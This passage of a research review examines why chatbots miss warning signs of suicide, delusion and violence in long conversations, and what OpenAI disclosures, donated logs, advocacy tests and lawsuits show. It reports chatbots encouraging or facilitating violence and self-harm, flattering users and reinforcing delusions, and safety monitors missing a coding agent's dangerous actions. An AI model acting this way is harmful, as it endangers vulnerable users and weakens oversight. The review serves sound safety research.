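One possible cause is that a model's tendency to continue a harmful answer it has started also applies across turns. If an assistant has already agreed that a user's neighbors are spying on them, advice on catching the neighbors fits the conversation better than sudden doubt.

Weilnhammer and colleagues tested whether earlier concessions affect later replies. They took conversations in which a reply had scored 7 or more for concern, replaced the first such reply with a calmer one, and continued both the original and edited versions. Later replies were less concerning in the edited version, and the difference lasted for the five turns they measured without clearly fading. This is the best evidence that earlier concessions do harm.

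The effect was modest, at about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale. Some of it may come from the judge, which could see the earlier reply in each version and may have let it influence the ratings of later ones. Rewriting the user's previous message to be calmer also lowered the concern score of the chatbot's next reply, so the chatbot's own earlier replies were not the only influence.

Diluted attention is another candidate. As a model writes each token, it gives every earlier token a score for relevance and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

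weight of token i = exp(score i) / Σ exp(score j)

Suppose a warning sign has an attention score of 5 and every other token has a score of 0. With 1,000 other tokens, the sign gets about 13% of the attention weight, but with 10,000 it gets only about 1.5%. To keep its share when the text grows tenfold, its score must rise by about 2.3. This dilution makes an early sign easier to miss in a long conversation, but it need not cause a miss, because a model can learn to raise the score and calculates many sets of weights at once.

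Kalinich and colleagues inserted statements with or without suicidal thoughts after up to 200 turns of real therapy transcripts. Models flagged the suicidal statements less reliably the later they appeared. In *Classifier Context Rot* (May 2026), Martin and Roger of Anthropic reported that leading models missed a coding agent's subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity. Dilution of the warning signs by other text could explain both results, but it poorly explains the gaps in the 21-turn experiment, where both versions contained about the same amount of text.

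Training may also leave models unprepared for long conversations. Salmani and Lewis point out that most safety training uses short examples with a single harmful prompt. A model trained this way gets little practice at refusing the tenth version of a request, or at connecting a remark about sleep with one about food fifteen messages earlier. OpenAI's 2026 training on conversational context is an attempt to correct this. Some recent models do better, which is consistent with this explanation, but they also differ from the others in many other ways.

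A model might also notice the signs and decide not to mention them. Peart and colleagues suggest that developers' rules could play a part. Under Anthropic's guidelines, Claude should offer information that a user would want but has not asked for, while under OpenAI's rules, the model must never override the user's request. These rules could affect whether a model brings up a user's sleep when the user has only asked for a pasta recipe. Peart and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data whether the rules cause the difference.

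Rein and colleagues found some support for the idea that models leave things out by preference. They showed each model pairs of replies in which one reply met a criterion the model had failed earlier. For criteria that made up 85% of the lost score, the models could identify the reply that met the criterion when told what it was, but did not prefer that reply when they weren't told. The models were comparing finished replies, so these preferences do not establish why a model left something out while writing.

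### When does a conversation become dangerous?

Testing whether a monitor reacts in time requires knowing when the danger began, and clinicians often disagree about that. Areias and colleagues had 426 conversations that at least two psychologists considered dangerous. The psychologists placed the onset at the same turn in 61.3% of them, one turn apart in 13.4%, and more than one turn apart in 25.4%.

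This limits what any timing score can mean. The Sword Health system first flagged danger at the same turn as the psychologists in 55.3% of the dangerous conversations, one turn late in 14.0%, and at least two turns late in 20.8%. The 55.3% is not far below the psychologists' agreement with one another. But a turn counted as dangerous if even one psychologist flagged it, so the system had to match the most cautious psychologist. It might have looked less late if it had been compared with a majority of them.

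The same problem explains the system's low score on individual turns. It caught 92% of dangerous conversations but only 57% of dangerous turns. The conversation figure probably matters more when a user's risk builds up over an hour, but a delay of two turns could be serious if the user is about to act.

Rein and colleagues had to give up measuring decline turn by turn. When clinicians labeled each turn separately, their agreement was about 0.03, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The same clinicians reached 0.64 when they applied detailed criteria to the final reply. A small difference in timing between two monitors may therefore reflect whose labels the researchers used.

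The exact turn matters less if signs of trouble tend to persist. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, looked for eight risky behaviors in chatbots' replies, such as claiming to have emotions or encouraging a user to stay for the chatbot's sake. They ran their detector on 6,237 replies from DelusionEval, a collection of real conversations that show signs of delusion. For each behavior, they calculated:

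lift = P(behavior in the next reply | behavior in this reply) / P(behavior in any reply)

A lift of 1 would mean that one occurrence of a behavior doesn't change the chance of another in the next reply. The values ranged from about 3.6 for claims of emotion to 7.3 for encouraging attachment, leaving out one behavior that was too rare. If a behavior with a lift of 7.3 appeared in 2% of all replies, it would appear in about 15% of the replies that followed an occurrence. A monitor that misses the first occurrence may well get another chance to detect the behavior, and there is good reason to make a monitor more sensitive once it has detected one.

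Some users and topics probably draw out the same behavior repeatedly, so the clustering does not show that one bad reply causes the next. Suppose a behavior appears in 20% of replies in half of all conversations and never in the other half. It would appear in 10% of all replies but in 20% of those that follow an occurrence, a lift of 2, even if no reply affected another.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

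*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) used 8,640 simulated crisis conversations. The user's condition worsened by design as each conversation went on, so more conversations of this kind would not show whether length itself makes detection worse. The judge was also given each reply without the earlier turns, so its ratings cannot show whether the chatbot had overlooked an earlier warning.

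A better experiment would start with one set of conversations and change a single feature at a time.

| What the researchers change | What they keep the same | What the result would test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add harmless turns before the warning signs | The signs and the user's persistence | Length itself |
| Make the user accept a refusal or keep pushing | The number of turns and the topic | Pressure |
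| Add more warning signs | The number of turns and the user's tone | Accumulating evidence |
| Switch the everyday task, such as from cooking to coursework | The signs and their positions | Topic |
| Replace the model's early concessions with careful replies | The user's messages | Earlier concessions |
| Train one copy on short conversations and another on long ones | The model and the amount of training text | Lack of practice |

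Each dangerous conversation would need to be paired with a similar harmless one. Otherwise, a model that starts flagging every user as at risk after 50 turns would seem to get better at detection. Researchers should also report both the risk of a first failure at each turn and the total risk, and give credit for good advice anywhere in the conversation. They could count any turn within the range clinicians chose as the onset of risk.

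As with single answers, the researchers could also ask a fresh copy of the model for its judgment at several points. If only the fresh copy responds to the danger, periodic checks by a second copy might be enough. If the fresh copy also misses the danger but detects it once the researchers remove the harmless turns, a short running record of warning signs would be more useful. If neither copy can connect the signs even in a short transcript, shortening the conversation would not help, and the developer needs to train the model to connect them.

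## What is known about missed warning signs in deployed assistants

Experiments with invented users can help explain why an assistant overlooks danger, but they can't show how often this happens to real people. Nearly all the records that could show this are held by the companies that run the assistants. Outsiders have to rely on what the companies disclose, chat logs that users donate, tests on dummy accounts, and lawsuits. Most of this evidence concerns ChatGPT, probably because it has the most users, so it doesn't help much in comparing assistants.

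Outsiders often cannot tell whether a system missed the danger or detected it but did not act, because they see only the reply.

### What OpenAI has disclosed

On August 26, 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. In its example, ChatGPT correctly suggests a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later gives an answer that its safety training should have prevented.

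OpenAI described two other failures in the same statement. Its filters let through some content they should have blocked, usually because a classifier underestimated how serious the content was. ChatGPT might also fail to recognize the danger when someone who hasn't slept for two nights says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. It could reinforce that belief by responding with curiosity. OpenAI gave no figures for any of these failures.

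OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. The figure leaves out users who only hint at suicide. OpenAI separately estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

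OpenAI estimated that an October 3 update to GPT-5 reduced the rate of replies that fell short of its written guidelines by 65% for suicide and self-harm and by about 80% for emotional reliance on the chatbot. The estimates compare the updated model's replies in live traffic with those of the August version. OpenAI did not publish the starting rate, and the comparison presumably leaves out conversations that its detection system missed.

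Clinicians who reviewed 630 replies to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. Across all the sensitive topics, the clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time about whether a reply was acceptable.

OpenAI reported that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable in long conversations, in a test built from realistic scenarios that were especially likely to cause failures. However, the results it showed were for conversations in which users asked for instructions for self-harm or suicide. The danger in such a request is plain, so the test measures whether ChatGPT keeps withholding the instructions, not whether it notices a user who is in danger but never asks for them.

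The gains also look less secure in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). It reports scores for the August and October versions on difficult conversations, two weeks after OpenAI first published scores for those versions. Each score is the share of replies that a grading model did not label unsafe.

| Test | Published | August version | October version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
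| User expresses intent to self-harm | October 2025 | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| User expresses intent to self-harm | November 2025 | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| User asks for self-harm instructions | October 2025 | 80.5% | 89.0% |
| User asks for self-harm instructions | November 2025 | 85.8% | 94.3% |

The update reduced unsafe replies to users who expressed intent by almost half in the October results, but not at all in the November results. The model got better at withholding instructions in both. OpenAI had probably changed the test conversations in between, but a gain that disappears with new conversations may not be large in ordinary use.

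Live traffic would be a better guide, but even OpenAI finds it hard to measure. Inadequate replies in sensitive situations are rare and its trials of new models are small, so OpenAI describes its early estimates as having "wide error bars".

### Logs from people who came to harm

Chat logs let researchers read what an assistant wrote instead of relying on a company's summary. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. All 19 logs showed signs of delusional thinking, and one user died by suicide.

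On average, each person had about 250 conversations and exchanged more than 20,000 messages. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, so the evidence about a person was often spread across many separate chats. One user asked the chatbot for a text that would preserve its personality and pasted it into new conversations. The user's beliefs could therefore carry over between chats, but OpenAI did not introduce its safety summaries until 2026.

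The Stanford-led team developed 28 codes for what users and chatbots wrote, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be conscious. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, read each message with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted, from 0 to 10. A code usually counted as present at a score of 7 or higher, but the codes for harm required at least 9. On 560 test messages, the model matched the majority of three human raters 77.9% of the time. Corrected for chance, its agreement with them was 0.57 out of 1, close to the 0.61 among the raters.

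Two researchers then read every message that the model had flagged as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flags for suicidal messages but only 82 of the 133 for violent ones, so nearly four in ten of the flags for violence were wrong even with a strict cutoff. The cutoff probably also excluded some suicidal or violent messages, and the coding could not identify a danger that emerged only over dozens of turns.

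The table shows how often the chatbot gave each kind of response within the next three messages. One reply could count in more than one row.

| Chatbot's response | After suicidal or self-harm thoughts | After violent thoughts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acknowledged the user's feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged the harm | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated the harm | 9.9% | 33.3% |

(One passage in the paper gives 17% for violence encouraged or facilitated, but the introduction and the detailed results both give a third.)

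The bottom row represents about seven suicidal messages and 27 violent ones. At least half of the violent messages drew neither encouragement nor discouragement.

In one exchange, a user who believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend wrote that he would kill people there. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back and then, if he still wanted to, take revenge. It responded directly to the threat but failed to treat it as a danger. The logs do not show whether a separate monitor flagged the exchange or whether anyone at the company read it.

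These percentages cannot be applied to ordinary users. Moore and colleagues recruited people through a support group, public announcements, journalists and word of mouth, and they excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. People whom a chatbot had steered toward help early on would have had little reason to volunteer. The sample was also small, so a few people may account for many of the worst replies.

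The logs are also somewhat dated, since about 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o and 12% with GPT-5. GPT-5 still flattered users and encouraged delusions, but the researchers had too little data to compare the two models.

### Signs spread across a conversation

Testers can choose the warning signs themselves, so they know when an assistant has missed one. For *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), researchers from the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media worked with psychiatrists at Stanford's Brainstorm Lab. They posed as teenagers with 13 kinds of mental health problem to test ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI.

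Common Sense Media found that four assistants generally took it seriously when a tester openly mentioned suicide in a single message, and suggested a crisis line or a trusted adult. They did much worse in longer conversations where the signs emerged gradually. All four missed some of these signs, which Common Sense Media calls "breadcrumbs".

For example, a tester's messages to Gemini had already included signs of psychosis when the tester announced an invention that could predict the future. Gemini congratulated the tester and asked what the device had revealed. Its reply showed no sign that it had recognized the danger.

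Meta AI failed in a different way. When a tester mentioned vomiting after meals, it suggested that this could be a sign of disordered eating. But when the tester said it was only an upset stomach, Meta AI dropped the subject and advised seeing a healthcare provider about the stomach problem.

Claude was better at connecting scattered signs. One tester mentioned an impulsive tattoo, trouble concentrating and a sudden plan to leave school. Claude linked these, grew more insistent as the conversation went on, and kept urging the tester to talk to a counselor or parent. But it treated a tester's pain after eating as a digestive problem, though it could have been a sign of an eating disorder.

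Common Sense Media concluded that chatbots process each message "somewhat independently", but its testers saw only the replies and could not tell whether a model had failed to connect the signs or had connected them without saying so. The assessment relies on selected examples and gives no failure rates for each assistant. Its conclusion is consistent with the controlled experiment in which most models responded worse when the signs were scattered.

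Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT shortly after OpenAI reported more than 95% reliability in long conversations. Its findings are compatible with OpenAI's figure, because a model can consistently refuse to give dangerous instructions and still miss warning signs in a teenager who never asks for such instructions.

### ChatGPT for Teens

A later test came closer to producing a miss rate. Testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched special protections for teenagers on August 18 (*ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). Three psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 different mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, which could be a hotline, a specific kind of professional or a general medical service.

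After the launch, ChatGPT offered at least one such resource in response to 74% of the 201 prompts, down from 77% before the launch. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%.

In most of these missed referrals, ChatGPT probably detected that something was wrong but responded less strongly than the psychiatrists wanted. It encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult in 94% of its replies to the 201 prompts, or all but about 12. About 52 replies offered no crisis resource, so at least 40 of those must have mentioned a trusted adult.

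The new version's replies also contained fewer questions, which matters because a teenager may never reveal how serious the situation is unless asked. Before the launch, almost every reply to these prompts contained a question, often to check whether the teenager was safe, but only 13% did afterward.

In another exchange, a tester described hearing voices, getting secret messages and not sleeping for three days, then claimed to be joking and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from its memory, though it still recommended talking to an adult. If it did remove them, later conversations would start without that evidence.

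ChatGPT also raised false alarms. It offered a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), though none of the 30 called for one. Teenagers who see such advice too often may stop reading it.

The testers also tried to trigger alerts to parents. They created more than a dozen new accounts, linked them to parent accounts, and wrote openly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. No alerts arrived. In one scenario, a tester posing as a 13-year-old asked for help with self-harm. ChatGPT steered the conversation away, so it evidently detected the danger, but the parent account received no alert.

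Two accounts that the testers had used for weeks did produce alerts, two each. The alerts on the first account, which they used before the launch, came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. Both alerts on the second, which they used after the launch, came within an hour of testing on those topics. Over the whole period, the testers sent these accounts 792 prompts that the psychiatrists thought called for a crisis resource. One alert could cover many messages, so each prompt didn't need its own alert.

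The institute concluded that alerts depend more on a history of worrying conversations than on how serious any one disclosure is. OpenAI disputed this, telling the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. It later added this requirement to its help pages. Only some of the new accounts had been linked for less than three hours, so the delay may explain some of the missing alerts but not all. The accounts that produced alerts had been both linked and used for weeks, which makes the institute's explanation hard to test.

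Even a clear failure would not show whether the classifier missed the conversation or a reviewer read it and decided against an alert. The institute reports that some mental health apps designed for teenagers phoned a parent or guardian within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure. A faster handover is therefore possible, at least for a smaller, purpose-built service.

In *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), OpenAI said that the testing did not accurately reflect how its safeguards work in practice, and that its own larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline displays to users under 18 over the same period. This doesn't contradict the institute's finding. Displays could rise because more teenagers used ChatGPT or because it showed hotlines to more people who did not need them, even if the share of teenagers in crisis who saw one fell.

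OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing, so the new protections may not have caused the differences. The institute did not measure how well its raters agreed. Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). This funding could encourage leniency, but the institute gave ChatGPT its worst rating. As an advocacy group, Common Sense Media also has some reason to draw attention to failures.

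### What the lawsuits allege

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide, sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025, the same day the company acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken. They allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious their son's conversations were but did not end them, Fortune (2025) reports. They also claim that OpenAI had technology to block such conversations and used it for requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to use it for self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

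OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its answer to the court, described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it.

The two sides disagree about blame, but both accounts imply that the system detected the danger. The parents say that OpenAI should have done more after that. If ChatGPT did recommend help more than 100 times, the repetition may show persistence or that the advice was not working. The count also doesn't cover what the chatbot wrote in its other replies.

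Charbel Habib, a Lebanese father, sued in October 2026 over the death of his 15-year-old son, Mathias. He believes ChatGPT convinced Mathias that a person of good character was bound to suffer. He told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, 2026) that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for a flourishing life) and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions. If his account is right, much of the danger lay in a gradual change in the boy's beliefs, which a classifier that looks for explicit statements could easily miss. A classifier sensitive enough to flag such philosophical talk would also flag many students.

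In another 2026 suit, a mother alleges that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's suicide. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026) reports that the daughter confided in the chatbot on the night she died. The system may therefore have received a warning sign, but that doesn't establish whether it detected one.

Two cases concern Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The state case is about whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, and the federal case is about whether it contributed to his suicide. Daily Journal (2026) reports that on April 13 a federal judge declined to pause the federal case while the state case continued. The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether the allegations are true.

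The number of lawsuits against OpenAI is growing. A February 3, 2026 order in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five suits for joint handling, including one by Allan Brooks, who had believed that the fate of the world depended on him. By December 1 there were 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

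Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on October 14 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They mainly claim that the company advertised its products as safe when they were harmful, with examples including ChatGPT promoting suicide and violence or failing to discourage them. Florida had filed a similar suit in June.

Lawsuits are poor evidence of how often assistants miss danger, because people sue after something has gone badly wrong. Each side also selects the messages that help its case. But a court can order a company to produce internal records that no outside tester can obtain. These could include a classifier's scores, the time of each flag, and what a reviewer decided. Such records could show whether better detection would have helped or whether, as with the first Tumbler Ridge account, the failure came after detection.

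### The missing denominator

Logs and lawsuits contain known failures. To turn these into a failure rate, one would also need to know how many warning signs the same systems caught:

miss rate = missed / (missed + caught)

If 100 people came to harm after an assistant missed a warning sign, the miss rate would be 10% if it had caught 900 similar cases and about 0.01% if it had caught a million. Nobody outside the companies knows which rate is closer to the truth. A count of 100 would also be too low, because most families never see the chats and many people who were in danger recover without telling anyone.

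OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% does not fill the gap, because the company has not published how accurate its detection is. A footnote says only that catching a useful share of unsafe conversations (recall) means accepting some false flags, which lower precision. The true number of people at risk is:

people at risk = people flagged × precision / recall

Suppose the system is right about all 1.2 million users it detects each week. If recall is 80%, 1.5 million people are at risk and the system misses 300,000. If recall is 50%, it misses 1.2 million. OpenAI may already have adjusted its estimate for misses, but it does not say so.

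Comparing two independent ways of finding people at risk can measure recall with less work than random sampling. Suppose a classifier finds 900 confirmed cases in a month, and a separate search by another model finds 200, including 150 of the same cases. The classifier caught 75% of the cases in the second search. If it is equally good at finding the rest, there were about 1,200 cases in all, and it missed 300. The true total would be higher if both methods overlook the same people, such as those who only hint at their plans.

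Several published figures together would supply what is missing.

| Figure a company could publish | What it would reveal |
| --- | --- |
| Conversations flagged for each kind of danger, and how many reviewers confirmed | How many warning signs the system caught and how many flags were false |
| Confirmed cases among conversations the system did not flag, with the sampling method | How many warning signs it failed to register |
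| Share of confirmed cases in which the assistant replied adequately, by length of conversation | How often it registered danger but responded badly |
| Alerts and referrals made, confirmed cases in which nobody outside was told, and the time from first sign to handover | How often a case stopped before reaching someone who could help |
| Known deaths and attacks involving users, and whether the system had flagged them beforehand | Which failures came before the worst outcomes |

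The child-safety advocate Josh Golin wants "hard numbers" on how many chats OpenAI flags and reviews each day, how many people review them and how long they spend on each, according to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*. Those figures would help show whether reviewers can keep up, but not how many dangerous chats never reach them.

Moore and colleagues ask companies to share anonymized records of harm with independent researchers and health authorities, along with borderline cases in which no harm followed. Without the borderline cases, researchers could not tell which early signs usually don't lead to harm.

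OpenAI's first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, could contain some of these figures. Companies would need to use the same definitions for their figures to be comparable, since a company that counts every veiled hint as a warning sign will report more misses than one that counts only explicit plans. Without a common standard, the company that searches hardest for its own failures could appear to have the least safe product.
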